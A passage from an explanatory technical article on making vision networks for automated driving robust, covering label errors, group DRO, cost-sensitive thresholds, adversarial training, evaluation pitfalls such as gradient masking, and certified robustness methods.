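But hard examples aren't always useful for training. Jiang and colleagues used the correct labels to select objects for which their detector's output was wrong or uncertain. After retraining, average precision on large vehicles was 0.34, no better than the 0.36 from choosing objects at random. Many of the hard objects were far away or mostly hidden, so they returned few laser points, and more training data can't supply information that the sensor didn't record. When the team used disagreement between detectors to find difficult objects, but kept only those within 50 metres and with more than 200 laser points, the share of large vehicles in the selection rose from 14% to 25%.

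### Correcting wrong labels

An example can also be hard because its label is wrong, and focal loss then puts extra weight on the mistake. *ObjectLab* (Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller, 2023) uses a trained detector to find such labels. It compares the detector's output with the human labels and ranks images by how likely they are to contain an overlooked object, a badly placed box or a wrong class, so people can check the most suspicious images first. On several datasets, including COCO, it found labelling errors more accurately than other scoring methods.

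Cleaning the test set matters too. Abrecht and colleagues point out that wrong labels can make a network look better or worse than it is, which can lead engineers to choose the wrong network.

A detector trained on the faulty labels may have learned the same mistakes. If labellers regularly left out people in wheelchairs, the detector may leave them out too, and comparing its detections with the labels will show no conflict. The detector may also disagree with a correct label when the object is unusual. The rarest objects that Jiang and colleagues found included wrongly labelled boxes, but also a real motorcycle underneath a trailer. Automatically deleting every suspicious example would therefore remove some of the most valuable ones.

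Replacing human labellers with AI doesn't remove this difficulty. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found that automatic labels sometimes included objects that people had missed, but the labelling models marked car batteries, a very rare class, as boxes or left them unlabelled.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

If engineers know which groups of inputs matter, they can train for the worst-performing group instead of the average. The method is called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) gives the objective as

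min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss_θ(x)

where θ stands for the network's weights, g for a group, n_g for the number of training examples in that group, and the sum covers those examples. In practice, training alternates between two steps: increasing the weight of the groups with the highest loss, then adjusting the network to reduce the weighted loss.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the objective can also be interpreted as a guard against uncertainty about how common each group will be after deployment. The worst possible mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so minimising that loss also limits the loss on every other mixture of the same groups.

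The earlier example of a million images shows how the two objectives differ. The network got 60% of the 1,000 overturned vehicles wrong and 0.04% of the other images. Suppose a change to the network would reduce the error rate for overturned vehicles to 10% but raise it for the other images to 0.1%. Total errors would rise from 1,000 to about 1,100, so training for the average would reject the change. Group DRO would accept it, because the worst group's error rate would fall from 60% to 10%. (Real training compares losses, but the reasoning is the same.)

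Whether the change makes the car safer depends on the consequences of the errors. The car would clearly be safer if the 600 extra errors on ordinary images were mislabelled shop signs, but it could be more dangerous if they were missed pedestrians.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example (*Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, 2026), although the network doesn't need these labels once it is trained. The method therefore can't protect a group that no one has identified, such as the patients without chest drains in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' X-ray study before a radiologist noticed them. A large weight also adds no new information. If a training set has five pictures of overturned lorries and each counts a thousand times, a large network can still memorise all five. The training loss for that group will then be close to zero, and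 the formula will no longer prioritise it, even if the network fails on the next overturned lorry.

Adding data or retraining can cause the same kind of trade-off, even without explicit weights. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for underrepresented cases may affect performance on others. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses 1,000 rare scenes to test what driving models forget when engineers retrain them on new material. Engineers who fix errors in one group of cases therefore have to retest all the others.

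### Making dangerous errors cost more

Group DRO weighs errors by where they occur, but a network can also make harmless and dangerous errors on the same image. Abrecht and colleagues note that ordinary cross-entropy doesn't take this into account, although mistaking a person for road is much more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. *Cost-sensitive learning* begins with a table of costs C(a, y), where a is the system's answer and y is the truth. For an input x, the system gives the answer with the lowest expected cost:

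choose a to minimise Σ P(y | x) C(a, y)

where the sum covers every possible truth y.

Suppose that missing a pedestrian costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and correct answers cost nothing. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, staying silent has an expected cost of 100p and reporting a pedestrian has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should report a pedestrian when 100p > 1 − p, or

p > 1/101, which is about 1%

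With equal costs, the threshold would be 50%.

| Probability of a pedestrian | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | Report |
| 2% | 2 | 0.98 | Report |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.995 | Stay silent |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | Stay silent |

If the network correctly gives a probability of 2% at 10,000 positions, 200 of them contain a pedestrian. With a penalty of 100 for each missed pedestrian and 1 for each false alarm, reporting none of the positions would give a total penalty of 20,000, and reporting all of them would give 9,800. Reporting all of them finds every pedestrian but produces 49 false alarms for each one. Braking hard for every report would also be dangerous, so the penalty for a false alarm has to reflect what the car does next. It should be much smaller if the car slows slightly until the next frame than if it makes an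 emergency stop in traffic.

Engineers can build the costs into training instead of changing the threshold. If each pedestrian example counts 100 times in the cross-entropy loss, and the network outputs q when the true probability is p, the average loss is

−100p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The expected weighted loss is smallest when q = 100p / (1 + 99p), which equals one half exactly when p = 1/101. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, weighting the loss and keeping the 50% threshold gives the same decisions as leaving the loss alone and lowering the threshold to 1/101. Showing each pedestrian example 100 times as often has the same effect. With limited data the results can differ, since the extra weight also changes which features the network learns. Under the weighted loss, q is no longer the probability of a pedestrian, because an output of 50% now means a real chance of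 about 1%. Engineers who also lowered the threshold would be applying the 100-fold weight twice.

The cost rule doesn't help when the network wrongly gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.1%. The expected cost of not reporting the pedestrian then appears to be only 0.1, so the system reports nothing. To catch this pedestrian by changing the costs, the engineers would have to set the cost of a miss at more than 999 times that of a false alarm, and the system would then report a pedestrian wherever the network gave at least a 0.1% probability of one.

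Such confident errors are common enough to matter. Abrecht and colleagues stress that a network's output scores do not reliably give the probability that it is correct. Engineers can *calibrate* the scores, adjusting them so that, for example, about 1% of the positions scored 1% in test images contain a pedestrian. But calibration gets worse on inputs unlike the training data, and even a well-calibrated network can be confidently wrong about one group. If it gives a score of 0.1% at 1,000,000 positions and 1,000 of them contain pedestrians, it is perfectly calibrated on average, even if all 1,000 pedestrians are people lying on the road.

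Attacks also produce confident errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST. Training on attacks, which the next section covers, addresses these errors more directly.

### Lowering confidence on unfamiliar images

*Outlier exposure* targets confident errors on objects that belong to none of the network's classes. During training, engineers mix in unrelated images and reward the network for being unsure about them. If f_j(x) is the probability that the network gives to class j, and there are k classes, each unrelated image adds this term to the loss:

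−(λ/k) Σ log f_j(x)

The sum covers all k classes, and λ sets the weight of the unrelated images. The term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. With ten classes and λ = 1, a network that gives each class 10% has a loss of 2.3 on an unrelated image, while one that gives a single class 99% and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 6.1. The ordinary loss still applies to the labelled images, so the network's predictions for familiar objects should stay confident.

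Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) report in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* that ordinary image classifiers often label unfamiliar inputs with high confidence. They list low-confidence training among the ways to detect such inputs. They found few studies of the problem in object detection and considered it an open question whether the leading methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs would work well there.

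Engineers must still choose the unrelated images, and no collection covers everything that might appear on a road. A network trained to be unsure about pictures of furniture and fish may still be confident about a horse-drawn carriage, which looks partly like a vehicle. The method also doesn't apply to familiar objects in unfamiliar poses, because the network should recognise an overturned lorry rather than be unsure about it.

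Low confidence is useful only if the rest of the car responds to it. A classifier output that assigns every class a probability of 10% can indicate that something is wrong, but many detectors discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold. Outlier exposure could therefore make such a detector less likely to label a fallen tree as a car but more likely to not report the tree.

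## How does adversarial training work, and how far has it got?

Adversarial training means attacking each training image, then adjusting the network's weights so that it classifies the attacked image correctly. It removes many nearby errors, but the best networks trained this way still misclassify about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and it usually makes the network somewhat less accurate on unaltered images.

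### One training step

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that any allowed change can produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and δ for a change to the image no larger than the budget ε. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

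For a linear classifier with two classes, Goodfellow and colleagues' attack makes the worst possible change to an image. Training on images changed this way removes the thousands of faint contributions that the attack adds up, because a pixel then helps the classifier only if it separates the classes by more than an attacker can move it.

For a deep network, no formula gives the worst change exactly, so engineers search for a bad one with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard method in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use these typical settings:

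1. Add a random change of up to 8/255 to every pixel value.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original, or outside the range from black to white.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves.
6. Calculate the loss on the resulting image, with the original label, and update the weights to reduce it.

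A pixel value can cross its allowed range in eight moves, so ten moves leave a little room for changes of direction. Each move needs its own gradient calculation, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

Searching with one large move instead of ten small ones takes less computation, but the network may learn to resist only that single move. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. At 4/255, the same method gave 61.6% robust accuracy. Adding random noise before the single move at 8/255 raised robust accuracy from 0% to about 42%.

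Newer one-step methods nearly match the ten-step search on small networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that had collapsed in about half of its runs. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, within about 0.1 points of a multi-step method.

### Balancing clean and attacked images

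The min-max objective trains only on attacked images, so it gives engineers no direct control over clean accuracy. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) addressed this with a loss called TRADES. They began by splitting the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The *boundary error* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of an image it labels differently. A network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy has an ordinary error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%, which add up to a robust error of 24.7%. Most of the remaining failures are therefore on images that the network classifies correctly when they are not attacked.

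TRADES has one term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far the attack moves the network's output probabilities, and β sets its weight. This term compares two outputs of the same network, so it does not use the correct label.

Raising β should lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy, but robust accuracy can stop improving. Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% when β was 3 and was 70.7% when β was 6. Earlier work on a different network design found that 5 was best, so engineers have to tune β for each design.

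### Robust overfitting and generated images

During long adversarial training, the training loss keeps falling and clean test accuracy stays steady, but accuracy on attacked test images begins to drop. This is called *robust overfitting*, and an engineer who watches only clean accuracy will miss it.

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) tests adversarial training on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. With the standard method, accuracy under attack fell from 30.6% for the best saved version of the network to 26.3% for the last, while accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 58.9% to 59.1%. In the rare classes, the best version classified only 18.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 2.1% under attack. A method designed for unequal class sizes raised those figures to 74.3% and 33.7%. Adversarial training on its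 own therefore does little for the clustered errors that come from scarce data.

One remedy is to keep the version of the network that does best on attacked validation images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that a more effective one is to add a very large number of images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to the training data. The diffusion model needs no photographs beyond the original training set.

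Wu and colleagues measured the effect by mixing real CIFAR-10 images with generated images from a pool of 50 million. They used a 40-step PGD attack and a vision transformer, a type of network that usually needs a lot of data.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

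A network trained only on generated images did far better on both clean and attacked images than one trained only on real photographs. This is probably because a large network can memorise the 50,000 real training images and their attacked versions, but not 50 million generated ones. Designs that need less data would probably gain less from generated images.

Larger networks and longer training further improve accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a larger one reached 72.2%. Training the larger one five times as long raised its accuracy to 75.0% under attack and 95.8% on clean images. Huang and colleagues have since found that classifiers become more accurate on both clean and attacked images if training also makes their internal representation of each image more like the diffusion model's.

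### Where the results stand

RobustBench is a public ranking of adversarially trained networks, all tested with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 networks from the ranking with that of ordinary networks. The gaps below are averages in percentage points. For the comparison by design, the table uses only the 90 robust networks for which there is a published result from an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

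| | CIFAR-10, pixel change up to 8/255 | CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance up to 0.5 | CIFAR-100, pixel change up to 8/255 | ImageNet, pixel change up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust networks | 98 | 20 | 38 | 30 |
| Average clean accuracy | 87.5% | 91.8% | 66.6% | 73.1% |
| Average robust accuracy | 53.4% | 76.4% | 32.1% | 46.7% |
| Gap to the best ordinary network | −12.0 | −7.7 | −29.5 | −17.9 |
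| Gap to an ordinary network of the same design | −7.9 | −4.0 | −14.0 | −8.5 |
| Most robust network, clean / robust | 93.6% / 75.3% | 95.5% / 87.3% | 75.1% / 44.8% | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network is 99.5% accurate, so the most robust one makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered images. Adversarial training causes only part of that difference, because the 99.5% network also has a stronger design. Ordinary networks with designs like the robust one's score about 95% to 96%. But the robust network also trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. An ordinary network trained on the same images might score higher, in which case comparing networks of similar design understates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

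The most robust network in each column uses *MeanSparse*, a step added after training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) calculated the average value of each internal channel over the training set, then replaced every value close to that average with the average. They reasoned that such small variations carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. On Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, this raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%.

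That last gain is less certain than the rest. Where MeanSparse replaces a value with the average, small changes to that value don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack can miss a promising direction. Amini and colleagues designed an attack to account for this replacement, and it reduced MeanSparse's benefit on a small network.

The ranking includes no network from after 2024. A later result by Wu and colleagues comes within 0.3 points of the best robust accuracy and keeps about two points more clean accuracy. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in only ten classes, has therefore stayed at about 75% for some time.

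### How far more computing could take it

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the results with a formula:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With perfect generated images, the fitted E corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The estimate assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024, and it extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

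To find out why any error should remain, three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. They got about 64% right on average. Assuming people would also correctly classify every image that the network did, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the projected limit.

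Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images to be invalid because the label no longer fitted the picture. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance because the attack had made a blurry horse look like a different animal. With the invalid images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8/255 can matter more than it would in a sharp photograph. Still, some of the errors in the standard benchmark clearly should not be trained away, though most should, since people could still recognise the other 1,902 images.

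More ordinary data helps much less than more adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 vision networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with visible changes such as coloured grids, added objects and artistic styles. Their fitted line for the average attack success rate is

55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images)

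which falls from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by about 3 points, and a tenfold increase in network size by about 13. The 3 points are probably too generous to data, since the networks with more data also tended to be larger. DINOv2-G, a large network trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest rate at 10.3%, and networks with about 155 times as much data only nearly matched it.

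### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss of clean accuracy is sometimes unavoidable, and constructed a problem to prove it. In a version with concrete numbers, every input contains one number, +1 or −1, that matches the input's class 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 random numbers, each only weakly related to the class, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

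Each faint number is almost useless on its own, but their sum identifies the class correctly 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift every number by 0.06 can change each average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the sum then identifies the class correctly only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong number is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No cleverer rule can escape the conflict:

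1. After the attack, the faint numbers of a class A input look exactly like those of class B.
2. If its strong number still points to A, as it does 95% of the time, the input looks just like one of the 5% of class B inputs whose strong number is misleading.
3. A classifier with 99% accuracy in both classes must label at least four-fifths of those unusual B inputs as B.
4. It therefore also labels at least four-fifths of the matching attacked A inputs as B, and its robust accuracy is at most about 24%.

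The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found suggest that real images may pose the same conflict.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets do not have this structure. In the datasets they measured, images of different classes were typically more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so perturbing a cat image and a dog image within that budget could not make them identical. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, and they attributed the gap to training methods that fail to find it.

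The existence of a robust classifier is a weak guarantee, though. A rule that gives every picture the label of its nearest training image would be robust around the training images but classify new photographs poorly. The attacked images that fooled Bartoldson's team also show that an image's distance from the original doesn't determine its correct label.

Evidence since then suggests that much of the gap is avoidable. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, generated images raised both accuracy and robustness by about 17 points, so the two are not always in conflict. Bunzel also found two robust networks that were about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, though one comparison used a related design because the exact one had no published result. Some of the older evidence for a conflict came from networks trained in the ordinary way. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*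 (2018) compared 18 such ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool, but this does not show what adversarial training can achieve with enough data.

In practice, nearly every robust network still loses some accuracy on clean images. *Robust Alignment* (2026) treats the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as an open problem and compares its own method with nine others from the preceding five years. On CIFAR-100 with small networks, one of those methods had 52.1% clean accuracy and 24.3% robust accuracy. Nobody has shown whether the loss can be eliminated on photographs as varied as ImageNet's.

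### Why the measured figure is only an upper bound

If an attack fools a network on an image, the network is certainly not robust there. If every attack fails, a harmful change may still exist that none of them found. The figures therefore fall in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

Only a mathematical proof covers every change within the budget, which is why certified accuracy bounds the true figure from below.

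A network's measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. One of the one-step networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.3% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Even strong attacks miss different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared two attacks that change only a few pixels. Over 13 CIFAR-10 tests, one attack fooled the networks on 455 images where the other failed, and the reverse happened on 263.

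The largest overestimates of robustness come from *gradient masking*, in which a defence disrupts the gradient without removing the errors. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published such a defence, called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer. It needed no adversarial training. Attacking it without limits also produced changes that looked to a person like the target class, which earlier researchers had associated with real robustness.

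Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, so the gradient was seldom useful for finding an attack. To get round this, they replaced the defence's CrossMax step with a plain average, searched for harmful changes to the image on that smoother version, and then tested those changes on the real defence. They also averaged each gradient over many draws of the random noise.

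| Attack, each row adding to the one above from PGD onwards | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These accuracies come from 100 test images, so each is uncertain by a few percentage points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far larger than that. The attack used only existing techniques. Fort found a bug in its first version that allowed changes much larger than the budget. The corrected attack saves its altered images, and a separate program checks the size of the changes.

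Such failures are common. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten detection methods, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and thirteen later defences, all broken by attacks designed for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued that testing a defence without adapting the attack to it is of very limited use.

Adversarial training has held up much better. Zhang and colleagues call it the exception among defences supported only by experiments, and Salvatore and colleagues' finding that robust networks have smaller class regions also suggests that it really changes what the networks compute. Its scores can still be somewhat too high. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews research showing that TRADES masks gradients under some settings. It also reviews an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. If an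 adversarially trained network scores 75%, the true figure is probably close to that and cannot be higher.

### Changes that the training did not include

Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 controls the loss only inside a small box around each image in pixel space. Many changes that look slight to a person fall far outside that box. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes values along a sharp black-and-white edge by the full brightness range, 32 times the budget, and rotation has the same effect. Light fog that blends every pixel with 20% mid-grey changes black and white areas by about 25/255, three times the budget.

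Changing the distance measure does not solve this. In a CIFAR-10 image, altering every value by 8/255 produces a faint haze, yet this change has almost the same Euclidean length (1.74) as turning a single black pixel white (1.73). A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per value has not been trained on the white pixel, whose three values each change by about 32 times that limit.

These networks fail even against the same kind of change if it is large enough. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy fell from 47% at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

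Sihui Dai and colleagues tested for this kind of gap in 2023 with MultiRobustBench, which runs nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 defended networks. Talluri reports that when the attacker can choose the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy falls below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because the attacker pushes the network towards wrong answers, whereas a random guess is sometimes right. This standard is severe because it includes the strongest setting of every attack, but a ranking based on one type of attack does not reveal the problem. In Talluri's own tests of leading networks, the worst-case score was 23.5 points below the average across attacks.

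Zimmerli and colleagues found the same limit with visible patterns. They overlaid semi-transparent geometric masks on half of the training images and retrained ResNet50. The retrained networks handled masks with new shapes but not new colours. Six people who classified masked photographs from ten easy classes were over 93% accurate even with the strongest masks.

Stickers are the most practical attack on a camera, because anyone can print one and the attacker doesn't have to alter the camera's data. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested printable patches on four image classifiers that had not had adversarial training. The success rate ranged from 40% to over 99%, and the classifier with the lowest rate was trained on a larger and more varied dataset.

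Engineers can train a network against several kinds of change together by using the worst one the inner search finds. Each kind adds computation, and protection against one can weaken protection against another. Talluri describes a later method from Dai and colleagues that adds new attacks to a network's training over time and preserves most of its resistance to the old ones. The method doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks that haven't yet been added.

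### Object detectors

An object detector can be trained with the same min-max objective, but its loss combines errors in the labels with errors in the positions of the boxes. A change to the image that most increases the label error may have little effect on the position error. Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang (2019) therefore made two attacked versions of each training image, one from the gradient of the label loss and one from the gradient of the position loss, and trained on whichever had the higher total loss. The resulting detectors resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones but were considerably less accurate on unaltered images.

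The attack that raises the total loss most is not necessarily the most dangerous one. Shifting the boxes of twenty parked cars may raise the loss more than hiding a single pedestrian. Engineers can give missed pedestrians more weight in the search, as in ordinary training, but they then have to check the effect on false alarms.

Compute is a further obstacle. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with a ten-step search takes nine times as much compute. If the same were true of Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' driving detector, one training run would take up to about 2,500 GPU hours instead of 282.

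## What can training with mathematical certificates guarantee?

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter a network's answer. Engineers can train networks so that such proofs are easy to find, but these networks are usually much less accurate. A certified answer can also be wrong, because the certificate proves only that the answer is stable. Nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "never misses a pedestrian" in a form that a computer could prove.

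Adversarial training alone rarely produces a network that anyone can certify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel value. It kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a leading verification program could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network may well be robust on several of those images, but proving it is hard because every known method that is guaranteed to give an answer can take exponentially long on a large network.

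### Following ranges through a network

The simplest proof method, *interval bound propagation*, works out the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose an attacker can move one pixel value, a, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and another, b, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. A unit that computes z = 2a − b gives its lowest value when a is low and b is high, and its highest value in the opposite case:

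lowest: 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5

highest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

So z lies in [0.5, 1.1]. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It doesn't change this range, but it would turn [−0.2, 0.7] into [0, 0.7]. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the process repeats until every class has a range of possible scores. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

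Interval arithmetic often fails to prove true statements. Suppose z is the score for "pedestrian" and the score for "road" is y = 2a − 2b, which lies in [0.2, 1.0]. The difference z − y equals b, which is never below 0.1, so "pedestrian" always scores higher. But the two ranges overlap, and they do not record that both scores depend on the same pixels. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot rule out a pedestrian score of 0.5 alongside a road score of 1.0, even though that would require a to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once.

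This slack grows with depth. The width of a unit's range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the absolute values of the weights into every unit add up to 10, five layers can widen the ranges 100,000-fold, even if most of the real effects cancel out.

### Training for narrow ranges

Certified training calculates the ordinary cross-entropy loss from the ranges, using the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. In the example, scores of 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 1.0 for "road" give a loss of 0.97. An attacker could cause a loss of at most 0.64, so the remaining 0.33 comes only from the ranges being too wide. A network that used b as the pedestrian score and 0 as the road score would make the same decisions, but its certified loss would be 0.64. Training therefore favours weights for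 which the simple arithmetic is nearly accurate.

Certified training minimises an overestimate of the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises an underestimate. Minimising an overestimate rules out many accurate networks along with the fragile ones. On CIFAR-10, training on interval bounds alone gave 67.5% clean accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy for perturbations of up to 2/255. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds tends to give worse networks. One explanation that Melis and colleagues cite is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

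Recent methods mix the two objectives. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, combines two losses. The first penalizes differences between the network's outputs on attacked images and the outputs of an adversarially trained "teacher" on the clean versions. The second is the interval loss. After training, they certify the network with a slower and more precise verifier, which splits hard cases into smaller ones. Giving the interval loss less weight raises clean accuracy. It also raises certified accuracy up to a point, but lowering the weight further makes certified accuracy drop sharply.

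AD-CERT reached 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255. The same network scored 68.4% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 65.1% and 68.4%. At 8/255 the limits are closer, at 35.8% and 36.7%, so loose proofs explain very little of the low score. The network itself seems less robust than its teacher, which had the same design and scored 42.0% under the same attacks.

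### Limiting how fast the scores can change

Another approach limits how sensitive the whole network is. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for Euclidean distance:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The √2 allows for an attacker who lowers the top score while raising the second. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.2, no change to the input shorter than about 0.49 (0.7 / √2) can alter the answer. Calculating this bound takes a single run of the network.

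Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network the product is usually so large that the radius is too small to be useful. Designers therefore give every layer a limit of 1, often by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also have to train the network to produce a large gap between the scores, because otherwise the certified radius is still valid but tiny.

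The restriction excludes some popular designs, such as vision transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The method does extend from networks that label whole images to those that label every pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses a Lipschitz version of one such network, DeepLabV3.

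### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* can be applied to any classifier, whatever its design. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate a theorem that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. It says that the winning label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

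(σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve probability Φ used earlier. With noise of 0.5 and a 99% majority, the runner-up has at most 1%, and the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The number comes from the worst case, in which the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. With 1% of the noisy copies wrong, no other arrangement of the errors lets an attacker overturn the vote with a smaller change. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the copies lies 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied.

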